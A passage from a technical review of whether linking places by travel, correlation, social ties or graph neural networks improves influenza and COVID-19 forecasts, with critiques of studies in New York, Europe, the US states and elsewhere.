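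An isolated model is less sensitive to such errors because it only has to match one state's curve. Dante avoids the problem by giving each state its own usual level. The military data probably helped Pei and colleagues because a single health system served all 35 states, though its patients are not typical of the population. CDC's figures would be harder to use because the usual level of ILI differs so much between states. Kramer and colleagues think differences in reporting between countries are the most likely reason their European model forecast no better than isolated ones.

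## Tests of travel networks in New York, Europe and elsewhere

Reporting differs much less within New York City than between European countries, because one health department collects the flu data for the whole city. *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City* (Yang, Olson and Shaman, 2016) compared a model that linked areas by travel with models that treated each area separately, both for the five boroughs and for 42 neighborhoods of about 200,000 people each. The data ran from 2008 to 2013 and covered five ordinary flu seasons, two of them incomplete, and the spring and fall waves of the 2009 pandemic.

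### Boroughs and neighborhoods

The links follow a gravity formula, but with population density in place of population. Manhattan has 19% of the city's residents but attracts the most commuters, and its density is 2.6 times the city average. In the model, people mix across the city only during the day on weekdays. At other times, each borough or neighborhood has a separate epidemic. As in the 35-state model, a Kalman filter corrects the model each week. It also estimates the exponents of the gravity formula from the flu data.

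Yang and colleagues forecast onset (when ILI+ would reach each of eight levels between 0.1% and 3%), duration (how many weeks it would stay there), and cumulative ILI+ over those weeks. An onset forecast counted as accurate if it was within one week of the truth. Duration forecasts had to be within two weeks and cumulative ILI+ forecasts within 20%, and both counted only if the onset forecast was accurate. The table shows how many percentage points the links added to the share of accurate forecasts, averaged over forecasts made from five weeks before the predicted event to five weeks after it.

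| Target | Boroughs, all outbreaks | Boroughs, ordinary seasons | Boroughs, pandemic | Neighborhoods, all outbreaks | Neighborhoods, ordinary seasons | Neighborhoods, pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | +1.8 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +4.0 | +7.4 | −2.5 |
| Duration | +0.9 | −3.6 | +8.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Cumulative ILI+ | +1.8 | −5.4 | +14 | −2.4 | −2.9 | −1.6 |

In ordinary seasons, links raised the accuracy of neighborhood onset forecasts by 14 points when the forecasts were made in the predicted onset week or up to five weeks before it. They made no difference to later forecasts. Links helped mainly at levels of 1% and below, early in an outbreak, when a neighborhood's own data provide little information.

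The 14-point gain for cumulative ILI+ in the pandemic is less useful than it looks, because it was largest when much of the total was already known. The gain was 3.6 points for forecasts made up to the predicted midpoint of the outbreak and 24 points for those made afterward. Over all seven outbreaks, links made borough forecasts of cumulative ILI+ 4.3 points less accurate up to the midpoint and 8.3 points more accurate after it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the pandemic virus moved through the city so fast that the boroughs' curves rose together and reinforced one another in the filter. This explanation is hard to check with only two pandemic waves.

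Their significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat neighborhoods in the same outbreak as independent. The p-value for the 4.0-point gain in neighborhood onset is about 2 × 10<sup>−68</sup>, which corresponds to 17 standard errors. If the differences in accuracy had a correlation of 0.5 between neighborhoods, the true standard errors would be about 4.6 times as large. The gain in onset would then be almost four standard errors from zero, the loss in cumulative ILI+ just under two and the loss in duration one. Correlation between successive weeks of an outbreak would weaken all three results further. The onset gain is therefore fairly convincing for these outbreaks, but the losses could be due to chance.

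### Why links might hurt small areas

Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the losses in neighborhoods. One is that the links were wrong. Neighborhoods differ in the ages of their residents and in how readily people go to an emergency department, and links based on commuting do not capture these differences.

The other is noise. In the linked model, the filter adjusts each neighborhood's estimate using the figures from the 41 others, so random jumps in one neighborhood's figures can affect the estimates for the rest. The filter also makes small adjustments based on chance correlations, and these can add up across the 41 others.

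To test the noise explanation, Yang and colleagues replaced the neighborhood figures with three-week and five-week moving averages. Both models became much more accurate, and the linked model's accuracy came closer to that of the isolated ones. This supports the explanation, though smoothing also removes real short-lived differences between neighborhoods. A forecaster could not smooth the data this way in real time, because each average was centered on its week and so included later data.

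The study also tested pooling in the method of analogues, which has no travel links. This method averaged past outbreaks, giving more weight to those whose curves correlated more strongly with the current one so far. One version used only the neighborhood's own past outbreaks, and the other used those of all 42 neighborhoods. Pooling provided 42 times as many curves, but they came from the same few outbreaks. The filter-based forecasts were largely more accurate than both versions, and Yang and colleagues did not report a test comparing the two versions with each other. The method of analogues was at a disadvantage with so few outbreaks to draw on, even though it could use later outbreaks to forecast earlier ones.

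### Twelve European countries

Kramer and colleagues linked twelve countries by commuting and air travel. They forecast eight seasons, from 2010–11 to 2017–18, separately for H1N1, H3N2 and influenza B. Early warning looked possible because onset in the first country came almost eight weeks before onset in the last, on average.

The linked model fitted past data closely, with a median correlation of 0.96 between its curves and the reported ones. This is weak evidence that it forecasts well, because the filter adjusts the model toward the data every week. In the forecasts, the isolated models predicted the peak week somewhat better, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on peak intensity, and the linked model predicted onset slightly better three to six weeks ahead. None of the differences was statistically significant.

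However, the significance test left out some of the cases in which links might have helped most. It included a week only if both models predicted an onset, so it ignored weeks in which only the linked model predicted one. There may have been quite a few of these, since the linked model produced 129 forecasts of an onset in the following week and the isolated models produced 48. This pattern did not hold further ahead, and some of the 129 may have been wrong. Kramer and colleagues also excluded weeks in which a country had not reported, because the isolated models could not make a forecast then. This made the comparison fair but removed another possible advantage of sharing.

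Both kinds of model easily beat a forecast based on past seasons, but this was a weak baseline. It set the probability for each week to the share of other seasons in which the event had fallen in exactly that week. With seven or fewer other seasons, most weeks got a probability of zero and the lowest possible score, −10. The baseline's average score for peak week was −7.95. Smoothing the historical distribution would have made it harder to beat.

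### Possible reasons for the European result

Kramer and colleagues mainly blame the flu data. Most countries did not reliably report how many patients their doctors saw in total, so they could not calculate the percentage with ILI. Some countries counted ILI, and others counted all acute respiratory infections, a broader category. Some tested all kinds of patients for flu, and others tested only severe cases.

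The researchers therefore had to guess what share of infections each country reported. They usually scaled a country's figures so that its mildest other season infected 15% of the population, as long as this didn't push any season above 50%. Suppose the mildest season really infected 5% of people in one country and 15% in its neighbor. The rule would set both to 15%, so the model would have three times as many infections crossing the border from the first country as it should.

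The commuting data also had gaps. Of the 132 possible routes between the twelve countries, counting each direction separately, only 46 to 58 had figures in a given season. Kramer and colleagues filled each gap with random values between zero and the European statistics office's minimum for publication. They doubt that this mattered much, since the missing flows were small. That seems right for routes such as Spain to Poland, which hardly anyone commutes.

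The model left out other travel by train and car, which may be a more serious gap. International commuting is only 0.9% of all commuting in Europe, so most people who carry flu across a land border are probably travelling for other reasons. Travel within a country may also affect its national flu curve more than travel between countries does. Charaudeau and colleagues found that commuting tracked the spread of flu between French departments, but the European model treats France as a single place.

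Finally, the linked model had a disadvantage unrelated to travel. It used the same values for all twelve countries for the length of infection, the duration of immunity and the two parameters that determine how transmission varies with humidity. The isolated models could estimate different values for each country. The comparison was therefore between complete pooling and no pooling, as well as between links and no links. If complete pooling made the forecasts worse, it could have canceled out a gain from the links. Kramer and colleagues could have checked by running the linked model with travel set to zero.

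### Twenty-eight European countries

A later European study did find a gain. Aalto, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring*, used ILI from 28 countries over ten seasons, 2014–15 to 2023–24, and compared three models:

- an isolated model for each country,
- a "mean-field" model, in which every country is exposed to the average level of infection in Europe, and
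- a network model with links from flights, ferries, cross-border workers and the number of people living near each land border.

The researchers tuned each model on the first four seasons, evaluated it on the other six, and reported results for the tuning period separately. An earlier version of the isolated models had been among the best in a European forecasting project in 2023–24, so they were a strong baseline.

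The researchers measured accuracy against a forecast of no change. Over the full ten years, the network model's error one to four weeks ahead was 23% lower than this reference and the isolated models' error was about 17% lower, which made the network model's error about 7% lower than that of the isolated models. When the researchers randomly deleted 60% of the data, this advantage grew to about 13%. A forecaster would hope for this result from sharing, but real reports tend to be late or missing for weeks at a time instead of disappearing at random.

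The mean-field model did almost as well as the network model overall, even though it contains no information about who travels where. But the network model was clearly best when a wave was beginning. In 2017–18, for example, flu reached the Baltic states later than the rest of Europe, and the network model caught the start of Latvia's wave while the other two models did not. The onset result is less secure than the overall one because the researchers defined onset periods by the European average, not by each country's own onset, and included seasons they had used for tuning.

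### Shared transmission rates

The network model shares information in two ways. Infected travelers raise the number of infections in other countries, as in any metapopulation model. But the model also pulls each country's transmission rate toward a reference value, which is roughly

0.8 × (average rate in linked countries) + 0.2 × (a fixed common value)

Suppose that one patient would infect an average of 1.6 people in the linked countries if everyone were susceptible, and that the common value is 1.1. The model then pulls its estimate for the country toward 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.5. This is a form of partial pooling, and it can be useful even if nobody crosses a border.

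Aalto and colleagues tested the sharing of transmission rates separately from the flow of infection between countries. When they stopped countries' transmission rates from influencing one another, the forecasts became markedly worse. A hybrid model that shared transmission rates through a European average, but modeled no flow of infection between countries, performed about as well as the full network model in most respects. Most of the overall gain seems to come from sharing statistical information, not from modeling travel, though the detailed links between countries still helped at the start of a wave.

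This could also explain why the two European studies disagree. A model that moves infections between countries depends on estimates of which country has more flu. A growth rate can be estimated without that comparison, because reported cases double when infections double, whether doctors report one case in ten or one in a hundred. Transmission rates are therefore easier to share between countries with different surveillance systems. Aalto and colleagues also estimated the share of infections each country reported and updated it over time, which may have reduced the problem that Kramer and colleagues had.

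### Does the kind of link matter?

Yang and colleagues replaced the gravity links between boroughs with census counts of commuters and found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.30). Their tests tend to exaggerate significance, so a p-value this high is fairly good evidence that the choice of links made little difference. The two versions were also not very different, because the gravity links produced commuter flows close to the census figures for most boroughs.

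Venkatramanan, Sadilek and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting influenza activity using machine-learned mobility map*, made a broader comparison. Their map uses phone location histories that Google users had agreed to store. Google used machine learning to divide the records into trips, counted the trips between areas, and added random noise to protect privacy. Several of the researchers worked at Google.

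The researchers ran the same epidemic model with links based on phone trips, census commuters, the radiation model or a gravity model, and also with no links. They calibrated all five versions in the same way, then forecast emergency visits in the five boroughs one to four weeks ahead. This is closer to an ablation than the comparisons by Yang and Kramer, because only the links changed.

In 2016–17, forecasts using phone trips, commuter data or the radiation model had similar errors, and all three did better than forecasts using the gravity model or no links between places. The ranking varied in 2015–16 and 2017–18, but the errors of these three remained similar. The radiation model is therefore useful for places without a census of commuters, since it requires little more than populations and distances.

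The poor result for gravity may differ from that of Yang and colleagues because the two studies used different gravity models. Venkatramanan and colleagues deliberately did not fit theirs to commuting data and fixed the distance exponent at 2. Yang and colleagues let the filter estimate the exponent, starting from values between 2 and 8, so their links could weaken much faster with distance. Flows in the fixed model had a correlation of only about 0.5 with those in the other networks, while phone trips and commuter flows had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. A gravity model may need some data on travel or disease to set its exponents.

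More puzzlingly, the version without links did better in the early weeks, especially before onset, and fell behind later. Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the same boroughs for onset and duration at low levels of flu. This may be because Yang's group forecast when flu would reach a given level, while Venkatramanan and colleagues forecast the number of visits. A model with links might time the rise better but still overestimate the small numbers before it. The two studies also covered different winters.

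In Australia, the same researchers forecast confirmed flu cases by state for the 2016 season. The versions based on phone trips and commuters did best, but even the version without links had a similar error. Few people travel between Australian states on a typical day. In the radiation model, only 0.4% of the population commutes out of its home state, compared with 11% out of a home county around New York. Such weak links may have little effect on a forecast once each state has its own cases.

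### Phone data and formulas in other settings

Studies of other diseases and places also suggest that more detailed travel data bring limited gains. In *Incorporating human mobility data improves forecasts of Dengue fever in Thailand*, Kiang, Santillana and colleagues (2021) forecast monthly cases of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, in 77 provinces. They added recent cases from the five provinces that sent the most travelers, according to the phone records of 11 million people. For forecasts one to three months ahead, this significantly improved accuracy in three of 231 comparisons (77 provinces at three forecast ranges) and significantly worsened it in eight. Chance alone would produce about 12 significant differences at the usual 5% level. Four to six months ahead, accuracy improved in 40 comparisons and worsened in eight.

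The longer-range gain is probably real, but it includes the benefit of using any other provinces' cases at all, which the basic model did not do. Choosing the five provinces with a gravity model usually improved forecasts too. Phone data did add information beyond distance for provinces more than 1,000 km apart, where pairs with more travel between them had more similar dengue curves. Among closer provinces, the amount of travel made no apparent difference.

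The choice of travel links can change how an epidemic spreads in simulations. Engebretsen, Engø-Monsen and colleagues (2020), in *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread*, simulated flu in Bangladesh with daily phone data and with simpler substitutes. The gravity model made outbreaks in different areas too close together in time, and the radiation model made them too far apart. Under the gravity model, the epidemic took off first in the division around Dhaka, the capital, wherever it had started, whereas with the phone data it usually took off first in the division where it had started. Replacing the daily phone data with a six-month average made little difference, which suggests that forecasters don't need daily travel data in ordinary times.

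*On the Use of Human Mobility Proxies for Modeling Epidemics* reports a similar comparison for three European countries. Phone data overestimated commuting, so epidemics simulated with it spread too fast, but they reached places in largely the same order as those simulated with census data. A forecaster could correct such an error by scaling all the links down. Both studies compared simulations with other simulations, so neither shows which links would have best forecast a real epidemic.

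*Mobility-informed metapopulation models predict the spatio-temporal spread of respiratory epidemics across scales* compared the order in which counties' epidemics began in real South Carolina outbreaks with their distance from the first county, measured by the strength of travel links. For flu in 2022–23, the rank correlation was 0.69 with links from the radiation model and 0.51 with links from actual commuting. The radiation model also did better for COVID-19 and RSV. But the correlation between county population alone and start dates was 0.64 in magnitude for flu and 0.75 for COVID-19, and the COVID-19 figure was higher than for either kind of link. The researchers worked backward from the size and timing of each county's peak to get the start dates, a method that tends to give larger counties earlier dates, so the radiation model may have done well partly because it favors large counties.

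Few studies compare real travel links with random ones. *Characterizing US Spatial Connectivity and Implications for Geographical Disease Dynamics* found that real travel links predicted when COVID-19 first reached US counties better than a random network did, and that fixed links did about as well as links that changed over time. A random network is a weak baseline because it ignores distance as well as travel. A gravity or radiation model would have been a stronger one.

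Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*, found that linking places barely improved COVID-19 forecasts for 28 European countries and 49 US states. They added a component to a neural network to mix each place's data with those of linked places. Links based on distance reduced the average error by 0.04%. Adding Google's data on workplace visits did not reliably help either, but these data measure how many people go to work in a place, not where they come from. A model can therefore use them to detect a lockdown but not to predict where infection will spread next.

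### Explaining the disagreement

The main forecasting tests differ in several respects at once:

| Places | Links | Target | Comparability of disease data | Result of adding links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 New York boroughs, 7 outbreaks | Gravity, fitted to flu data | Onset, duration, cumulative ILI+ | High, except Staten Island, which mostly counted hospitalized patients | Small gains overall; losses for duration and cumulative ILI+ in ordinary seasons |
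| 42 New York neighborhoods, 7 outbreaks | Same | Same | Same, but noisier | Gain for onset, losses for the rest |
| 12 European countries, 8 seasons | Commuters and flights | Onset, peak week, peak intensity | Low | No significant difference |
| 28 European countries, 10 seasons | Flights, ferries, commuters, land borders | ILI 1–4 weeks ahead | Low, with estimated reporting rates | Error about 7% lower |
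| 5 New York boroughs, 3 seasons | Phones, commuters, radiation, gravity | Emergency visits 1–4 weeks ahead | High | Lower error in 2016–17, except with gravity |
| Australian states, 1 season | Same | Confirmed cases 1–4 weeks ahead | Fairly high | Little difference |
| 77 Thai provinces, 7 years | Phones, gravity | Dengue cases 1–6 months ahead | Fairly high | Little difference up to 3 months, some gains later |

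The studies disagree partly because they forecast different targets. In New York's ordinary seasons and in the 35-state test, links between places improved forecasts of onset more than forecasts of later features of the outbreak. The detailed European network helped most at the start of waves. Studies that mainly score forecasts of peaks, or of weeks when the local epidemic is already under way, will therefore tend to find less benefit.

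Strict scoring can also hide a small gain. Yang and colleagues counted an onset forecast as correct if it was within a week of the true onset, while Kramer and colleagues scored only the probability that a forecast gave to the exact week.

Small areas can gain the most from outside data, but the data they share are also the noisiest. This may be why sharing improved onset forecasts most for neighborhoods but also most clearly worsened their forecasts of other targets. In Europe, where the smallest units were whole countries, Aalto and colleagues found larger gains in countries with small populations and a lot of cross-border travel, such as Austria and Slovakia.

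Differences between countries' surveillance systems probably hurt the twelve-country model, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since the 28-country model also used data from national systems and still improved forecasts. The two models also differed in how they shared parameters, what travel they included and what they forecast. Nobody has run both on the same data, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

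Most of these tests also cannot separate the effect of travel from the effect of other shared information. The linked New York model estimated the length of infection and several other parameters for the whole city at once, though it adjusted the transmission rate for each locality. The European model likewise estimated these parameters for all twelve countries at once. The coupled model of ten US regions had a similar problem because its developers fitted it to the national curve. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run four versions of a model on the same outbreaks: with and without travel links, each with parameters either shared or estimated separately.

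## Links between places estimated from disease and online data

A forecaster without travel data can estimate links from disease records by looking for places whose curves rise and fall together. The usual measure is the correlation between two states' weekly figures. To look for early warning, the forecaster shifts one curve by a week or more and checks whether the correlation increases. If Nevada's curve best matches Maine's when shifted three weeks later, Nevada's current figure may help forecast Maine's in three weeks.

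Lu, Hattab and colleagues (2019), in *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States*, calculated correlations in influenza-like illness between 37 states. The states fell into five clusters, and many of those in the Southeast, the West and the Northeast shared a cluster with their neighbors, so the correlations partly reflect geography.

### Statistical links and routes of infection

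Flu could rise in Minnesota and Maine at the same time even if nobody traveled between them, for example if cold, dry air reached both states in the same week and their schools reopened on the same Monday in January. Their flu curves would be correlated, but this statistical link would not mean that infection had spread between the states.

A forecaster can still use such a link. If Maine's figure is late, Minnesota's is a reasonable guide to it. But restricting travel between the two states would achieve nothing, and the link would fail in a winter when cold air reached only one of them.

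Much of the correlation between any two states' ILI comes from the winter rise they share. Suppose 80% of the variance in each state's ILI comes from a seasonal cycle that is the same in every state and every year, and the rest is independent. The correlation between two states will be 0.8, but a forecaster who already knows the time of year can't use an unusually high figure in one state to improve a forecast for the other. Correlating each state's departures from its usual level for the week would avoid this problem.

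Shifting a curve by a fixed number of weeks also assumes that the delay never changes. *TrendGNN* (2025) reports especially good forecasts of COVID-related indicators with a similarity measure that allows for misaligned timing, though it linked indicators rather than places.

The biggest difficulty is the number of possible links. Fifty states have 2,450 links, counting each direction separately, and some will look strong by chance. *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2021) tested a vector autoregression, which predicts each place's figure from the previous week's figures in every place, with a separate coefficient for each pair. With 51 places, the model had 52 coefficients per place, including a constant, and only 104 weeks of data to estimate them from. The model's mean squared error was 1.556, compared with 0.473 for repeating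 the previous week's figure.

One remedy is to calculate the weights beforehand and estimate only the effect of the weighted sum. Researchers did this for the ten HHS regions using Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu activity from searches until 2015. They multiplied Google's estimate for each of the other nine regions by its correlation with the target region in the previous year, and summed the results. Including this sum in a regression reduced the error in estimating laboratory-confirmed flu by 2.1% for the current week (6.3% during epidemics) and 1.7% for the following week.

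The reduction was 31% in Region 2 during the 2009 pandemic, when Google's estimates were first too low and then too high. The other regions' estimates evidently helped correct Google's errors. A plain average of the regions might have done this nearly as well.

### ARGONet

Lu and colleagues combined two estimates of each state's ILI. The local one, ARGO, is a regression on Google searches, electronic health records and the state's own ILI over the previous 52 weeks. They refitted it every week to the latest 104 weeks of data using the LASSO, which sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero.

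The other estimate, Net, also comes from a LASSO regression. Its predictors are the state's own ILI for the last 52 weeks and four weeks of ILI from each of the other 36 states, including the current week. CDC has not yet published the current week's figures, so Net uses ARGO's estimates of them. The regression has 196 possible predictors and only 104 weeks of training data, which is why it needs the LASSO.

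The combined method, ARGONet, uses the estimate from either ARGO or Net, whichever had the lower root mean squared error (RMSE) over the last one, two or three weeks. The researchers chose the number of weeks for each state from earlier data. Suppose a state's number is two, and ARGO's last two errors were 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points while Net's were 0.4 and 0.2. ARGO's RMSE is 0.41 and Net's is 0.32, so ARGONet uses Net's estimate this week.

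Lu and colleagues tested the method on data from September 2014 to May 2017. Net alone had a lower RMSE than ARGO in half of the states and a higher one in the rest, by similar margins. ARGONet had a lower RMSE than ARGO in 29 of the 37 states, and its losses in the other eight were smaller than Net's. In a given state and season, ARGONet ranked first of the three methods less often than either ARGO or Net, but it ranked first or second much more often, and its gain came from avoiding bad estimates.

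This is good evidence that other states' data can help if the forecaster can ignore them when they don't. However, some of the gain may come from having two estimates to choose between, since a second estimate based only on the state's own history might also have been more accurate than ARGO's in some of its bad weeks.

Lu and colleagues suspect that Net helps most in states with poor data next to states with good data, but they did not test this. They also warn that disease activity in two neighboring states may rise and fall together for a few seasons and then stop doing so. Net estimates its links from two years of data, which cover only about two winters.

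### ARGOX and the states it leaves alone

Yang, Ning and Kou then developed ARGOX, which combines Google searches at the state, regional and national levels. It also uses how weekly changes in ILI correlate between states. If ILI in Oregon and California usually rises in the same weeks, a jump in Oregon's flu searches raises the estimate for California too. To limit the effect of chance patterns, ARGOX halves the estimated covariances between different series.

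The table shows mean squared errors, in squared percentage points. The 51 places are 49 states, Washington, DC and New York City.

| Method | 37 states, 2014–17 | 51 places, 2014–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's figure | – | 0.473 |
| Vector autoregression | – | 1.556 |
| ARGONet | 0.418 | – |
| ARGOX | 0.269 | 0.340 |

ARGOX's error was 36% lower than ARGONet's and 28% lower than the error from using last week's figure as the estimate. ARGONet did worse than last week's figure in a large share of the states, so its estimates were not always good even when they improved on ARGO's. ARGOX beat last week's figure in all 51 places, but the search data may explain this as much as the links between places. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) describes a related method for the HHS regions that combined regional and national search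 data and had 30% less error than the best alternative tested.

Yang, Ning and Kou modeled seven states without using other states' data. They chose Alaska and Hawaii because of their location, and Vermont, Maine, Montana, North Dakota and South Dakota because their ILI was the least correlated with ILI elsewhere. Montana should have a lot to gain from sharing because its data are noisy, but the noise also lowers its correlation with other states and makes useful links harder to find.

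### From the current week to later weeks

All these ARGONet and ARGOX results are nowcasts, meaning estimates of the current week's ILI made before CDC publishes it. This roughly corresponds to FluSight's one-week-ahead target. A better nowcast gives a forecast a better starting point, but it doesn't show that the links can predict where flu will rise next month. Lu and colleagues also had only final ILI figures, so their tests don't show how well the links work with provisional ones.

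Researchers in France tested a version of ARGONet on actual forecasts for 12 regions from January 2015 to March 2017. For the current week, the combined method was best in seven regions and the local estimate in five. For forecasts one and two weeks ahead, the combined method was best in all 12. In the region with the largest gain, its error was about 60% lower than the local model's one week ahead and 30% lower two weeks ahead.

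It makes sense that the links would matter more for forecasts further ahead, because searches and health records contain a lot of information about this week's flu in a region but less about next week's. However, the test covered only about three winters, and the researchers tried three ways of combining the estimates on the same data. A simple average of the two estimates worked best for forecasts two weeks ahead. Averaging reduces errors when two forecasts are wrong in different ways, and the network estimate tended to overshoot peaks.

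### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network can learn more complicated links than a regression. Each place is a node, and each link between two places is an edge with a weight. The network describes each place with a list of numbers, called features, which it calculates from recent disease data. It then updates them by message passing:

new features of i = g(Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> W h<sub>j</sub> + b)

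Here h<sub>j</sub> holds the features of place j, a<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of the edge from j to i, and g is a nonlinear function. W and b are fitted during training and are the same for every place.

Suppose each state has one feature, its recent growth in flu, and the formula only takes a weighted average. Montana's growth is 1.0, Idaho's is 1.6 and Wyoming's is 1.2. If the weights are 0.5 for Montana, 0.3 for Idaho and 0.2 for Wyoming, Montana's new value is 0.5 + 0.48 + 0.24 = 1.22. A second round of message passing would also bring in data from Idaho's other neighbors, such as Oregon.

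The modeler can fix the edges in advance, using borders, distances or commuter counts, or let the network learn them. Learned edges are weights that reduce the forecast error in training, so they don't necessarily correspond to travel or infection.

An influential early example is Cola-GNN, which Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Graph Message Passing with Cross-location Attentions for Long-term ILI Prediction*. It makes a forecast in these steps:

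1. A recurrent neural network, which processes a series one week at a time, summarizes each place's last 20 weeks as a list of numbers.
2. For every pair of places, an attention formula turns the two summaries into a weight. The weight from Idaho to Montana can differ from the weight from Montana to Idaho, and both change as new data arrive.
3. The model mixes these weights with a map of which places share a border. For each pair, training determines how much the border counts.
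4. A set of filters extracts ten features from each place's last 20 weeks.
5. Two rounds of message passing combine these features across places, using the weights from step 3.
6. The model combines the result with the place's own summary from step 1 to forecast one future week. Each forecast range needs a separately trained model.

Deng and colleagues tested Cola-GNN on counts of ILI patients in 49 US states, the ten HHS regions and Japan's 47 prefectures. The table gives the RMSE in patients. The recurrent network uses the same parameters for every place but has no links between them. The version with border edges is Cola-GNN without the learned weights.

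| Places and weeks ahead | Recurrent network, no links | Cola-GNN, border edges | Cola-GNN, learned edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states, 2 | 149 | 138 | 136 |
| US states, 5 | 217 | 202 | 202 |
| US states, 15 | 315 | 246 | 232 |
| HHS regions, 2 | 513 | 499 | 483 |
| HHS regions, 15 | 1,434 | 1,292 | 1,218 |
| Japan, 2 | 1,001 | 942 | 919 |
| Japan, 15 | 1,629 | 1,576 | 1,500 |

Learning the edges reduced the error in the US data by 0 to 3% for forecasts two and five weeks ahead, and by about 6% for forecasts fifteen weeks ahead. The gap between Cola-GNN and the recurrent network is larger, at 26% in state forecasts fifteen weeks ahead, but Cola-GNN also has the filters from step 4. Deng and colleagues did not test a version with the filters but no edges.

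The long-range gains also need to be compared with a better baseline. A forecaster predicting 15 weeks ahead would normally start from the average for the target week in past seasons. Cola-GNN and the models in the table received only the last 20 weeks of data, without the date. Other places' curves may have helped partly by showing how far the season had progressed, which the date would also show.

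In one example, the learned weights for Region 5, in the Midwest, were highest for Regions 3 and 4, where flu also rose early, and lowest for Regions 1 and 8, where it rose later. This suggests that the weights reflected similar timing, and not necessarily which places infected the Midwest.

### Graph models against simpler forecasts

In *SpatialEpiBench*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) tested Cola-GNN and ten other models that use links between places on 11 datasets, mostly COVID-19 records from US states. They compared these models with three methods that forecast each place from its own data: repeating the last value, ARIMA, and a simple linear model called DLinear. They retrained the models regularly as new data became available, whereas Deng and colleagues used a single split between training and test data.

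Every model, with or without links, was less accurate than a baseline that repeats the last value in more than half of its forecasts. For weekly ILI, all of the models had a higher error than the baseline one week ahead, though some did slightly better than it four weeks ahead. The models with links had errors up to 12% higher than the baseline during outbreaks, when repeating the last value should work badly and data from neighboring places might give early warning.

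Lyu and colleagues then added calendar information, equations for the spread of infection and other aids to the models. Even when they picked the best combination for each model and dataset, the models with links between places had no consistent advantage over those without.

To test the edges more directly, the researchers ran TusoAI, an AI agent that writes and improves forecasting code, for 24 hours and told it to use borders. It tried more than 250 ways of representing them. The resulting model was more accurate than a forecast that repeats the last value on six of the 11 datasets. When the researchers removed everything in the model that used borders, it kept much of this advantage and became more accurate on many datasets.

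This is consistent with the tiny gain that Guo and colleagues got from distance links. Other kinds of links could still help, because Lyu and colleagues supplied borders but no travel data. Cola-GNN could learn other links from the disease data, but each model trained on only the latest 100 observations, which is less than two years of weekly ILI data. That may be too little to learn which of 2,450 links matter.

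### Links from Facebook friendships

Friendships on Facebook offer a way to estimate links without using disease data. In *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025) took the strength of the link between two states from Meta's Social Connectedness Index:

SC<sub>ij</sub> = friendships between i and j / (users in i × users in j)

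Each state's links were scaled to add up to 1, then used as weights to average the other states' daily COVID-19 hospitalization rates. Suppose Montana's weights are 0.5 for Idaho, 0.3 for Wyoming and 0.2 for California, and these states have 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 hospitalizations per 10,000 people. Montana's average is 0.6 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.84 per 10,000.

The index divides by the number of users in both states, so Wyoming can get a higher weight than California even if Montanans have more friends in California. The share of Montanans' friends who live in each state would probably be better for estimating how much infection travelers bring in.

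The researchers gave this average to a recurrent neural network, together with the state's own cases and hospitalizations. They tested the model with and without the average on ten weekly forecast dates during the Omicron wave, from December 2021 to February 2022. The mean absolute error over the next 28 days was 65.7 hospitalizations per state with the average and 78.7 without it, a reduction of 16%. Including the average slightly worsened forecasts one day ahead and helped most four weeks ahead, when it reduced the error by about 23 hospitalizations.

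This ablation is clearer than most because the rest of the model stayed the same. But it removed all information about hospitalizations in other states, so the gain may have little to do with friendship. In early January, hospitalizations were already falling in some eastern states while California and Texas were still approaching their peaks. Almost any average that included the eastern states could have helped a model predict the later declines. Wang and colleagues did not compare the friendship weights with equal weights or weights based on distance.

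The full model also beat the main combined forecast from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the counterpart of FluSight. The combined forecast had an error of 108.1. The version without links beat it by about 70% as much as the full model did, so most of the full model's lead came from other features. All ten forecast dates fell in one wave, so they provide little evidence about how the links would perform in the next wave.

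Adding more information about connected states could also make forecasts worse. When Wang and colleagues included a friendship-weighted average of cases as well as hospitalizations, the error nearly doubled, to 127.3. Omicron had changed the relationship between cases and hospitalizations, with about 29 reported cases per hospitalization, compared with 13 during the earlier Delta wave. Cases in connected states may have been a correct sign of more infections but a misleading guide to how many people would need a hospital bed.

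## One model trained on many places and data sources

A forecaster can also share information without linking places, by fitting one forecasting rule, called a global model, to the histories of many places. The forecaster then applies the same rule to Montana's recent figures to forecast flu in Montana and to Texas's to forecast flu in Texas.

Suppose flu admissions in Montana rise by 40% in the first week of December. Montana's records may contain only two or three similar weeks, but the records of all fifty states contain many more. A model trained on all of them can learn how such a rise usually continues, even if it has no data for that week from neighboring states such as Idaho.

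In the table, x<sub>i</sub> stands for the recent data of place i and f for the forecasting rule.

| Approach | Forecast for place i | What comes from other places |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated model | f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) | Nothing |
| Partial pooling | f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), with parameters pulled toward the group's average | Typical parameters |
| Network links | f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>, …) | Current figures |
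| Global model | f(x<sub>i</sub>) | The rule |
| Global model with links | f(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>, …) | The rule and current figures |

Cola-GNN is a global model with links, because its fitted parameters are the same for every place.

A global model resembles complete pooling, but its forecasts still differ between places because their recent data differ. If the place name is an input, a flexible model can also learn that Puerto Rico behaves differently, provided the data show it clearly enough. In a hierarchical model, the estimated variance between places determines how much they share, whereas in a global machine-learning model the amount of sharing depends on the inputs and the fitting method, and no single number measures it.

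### How Flusion works

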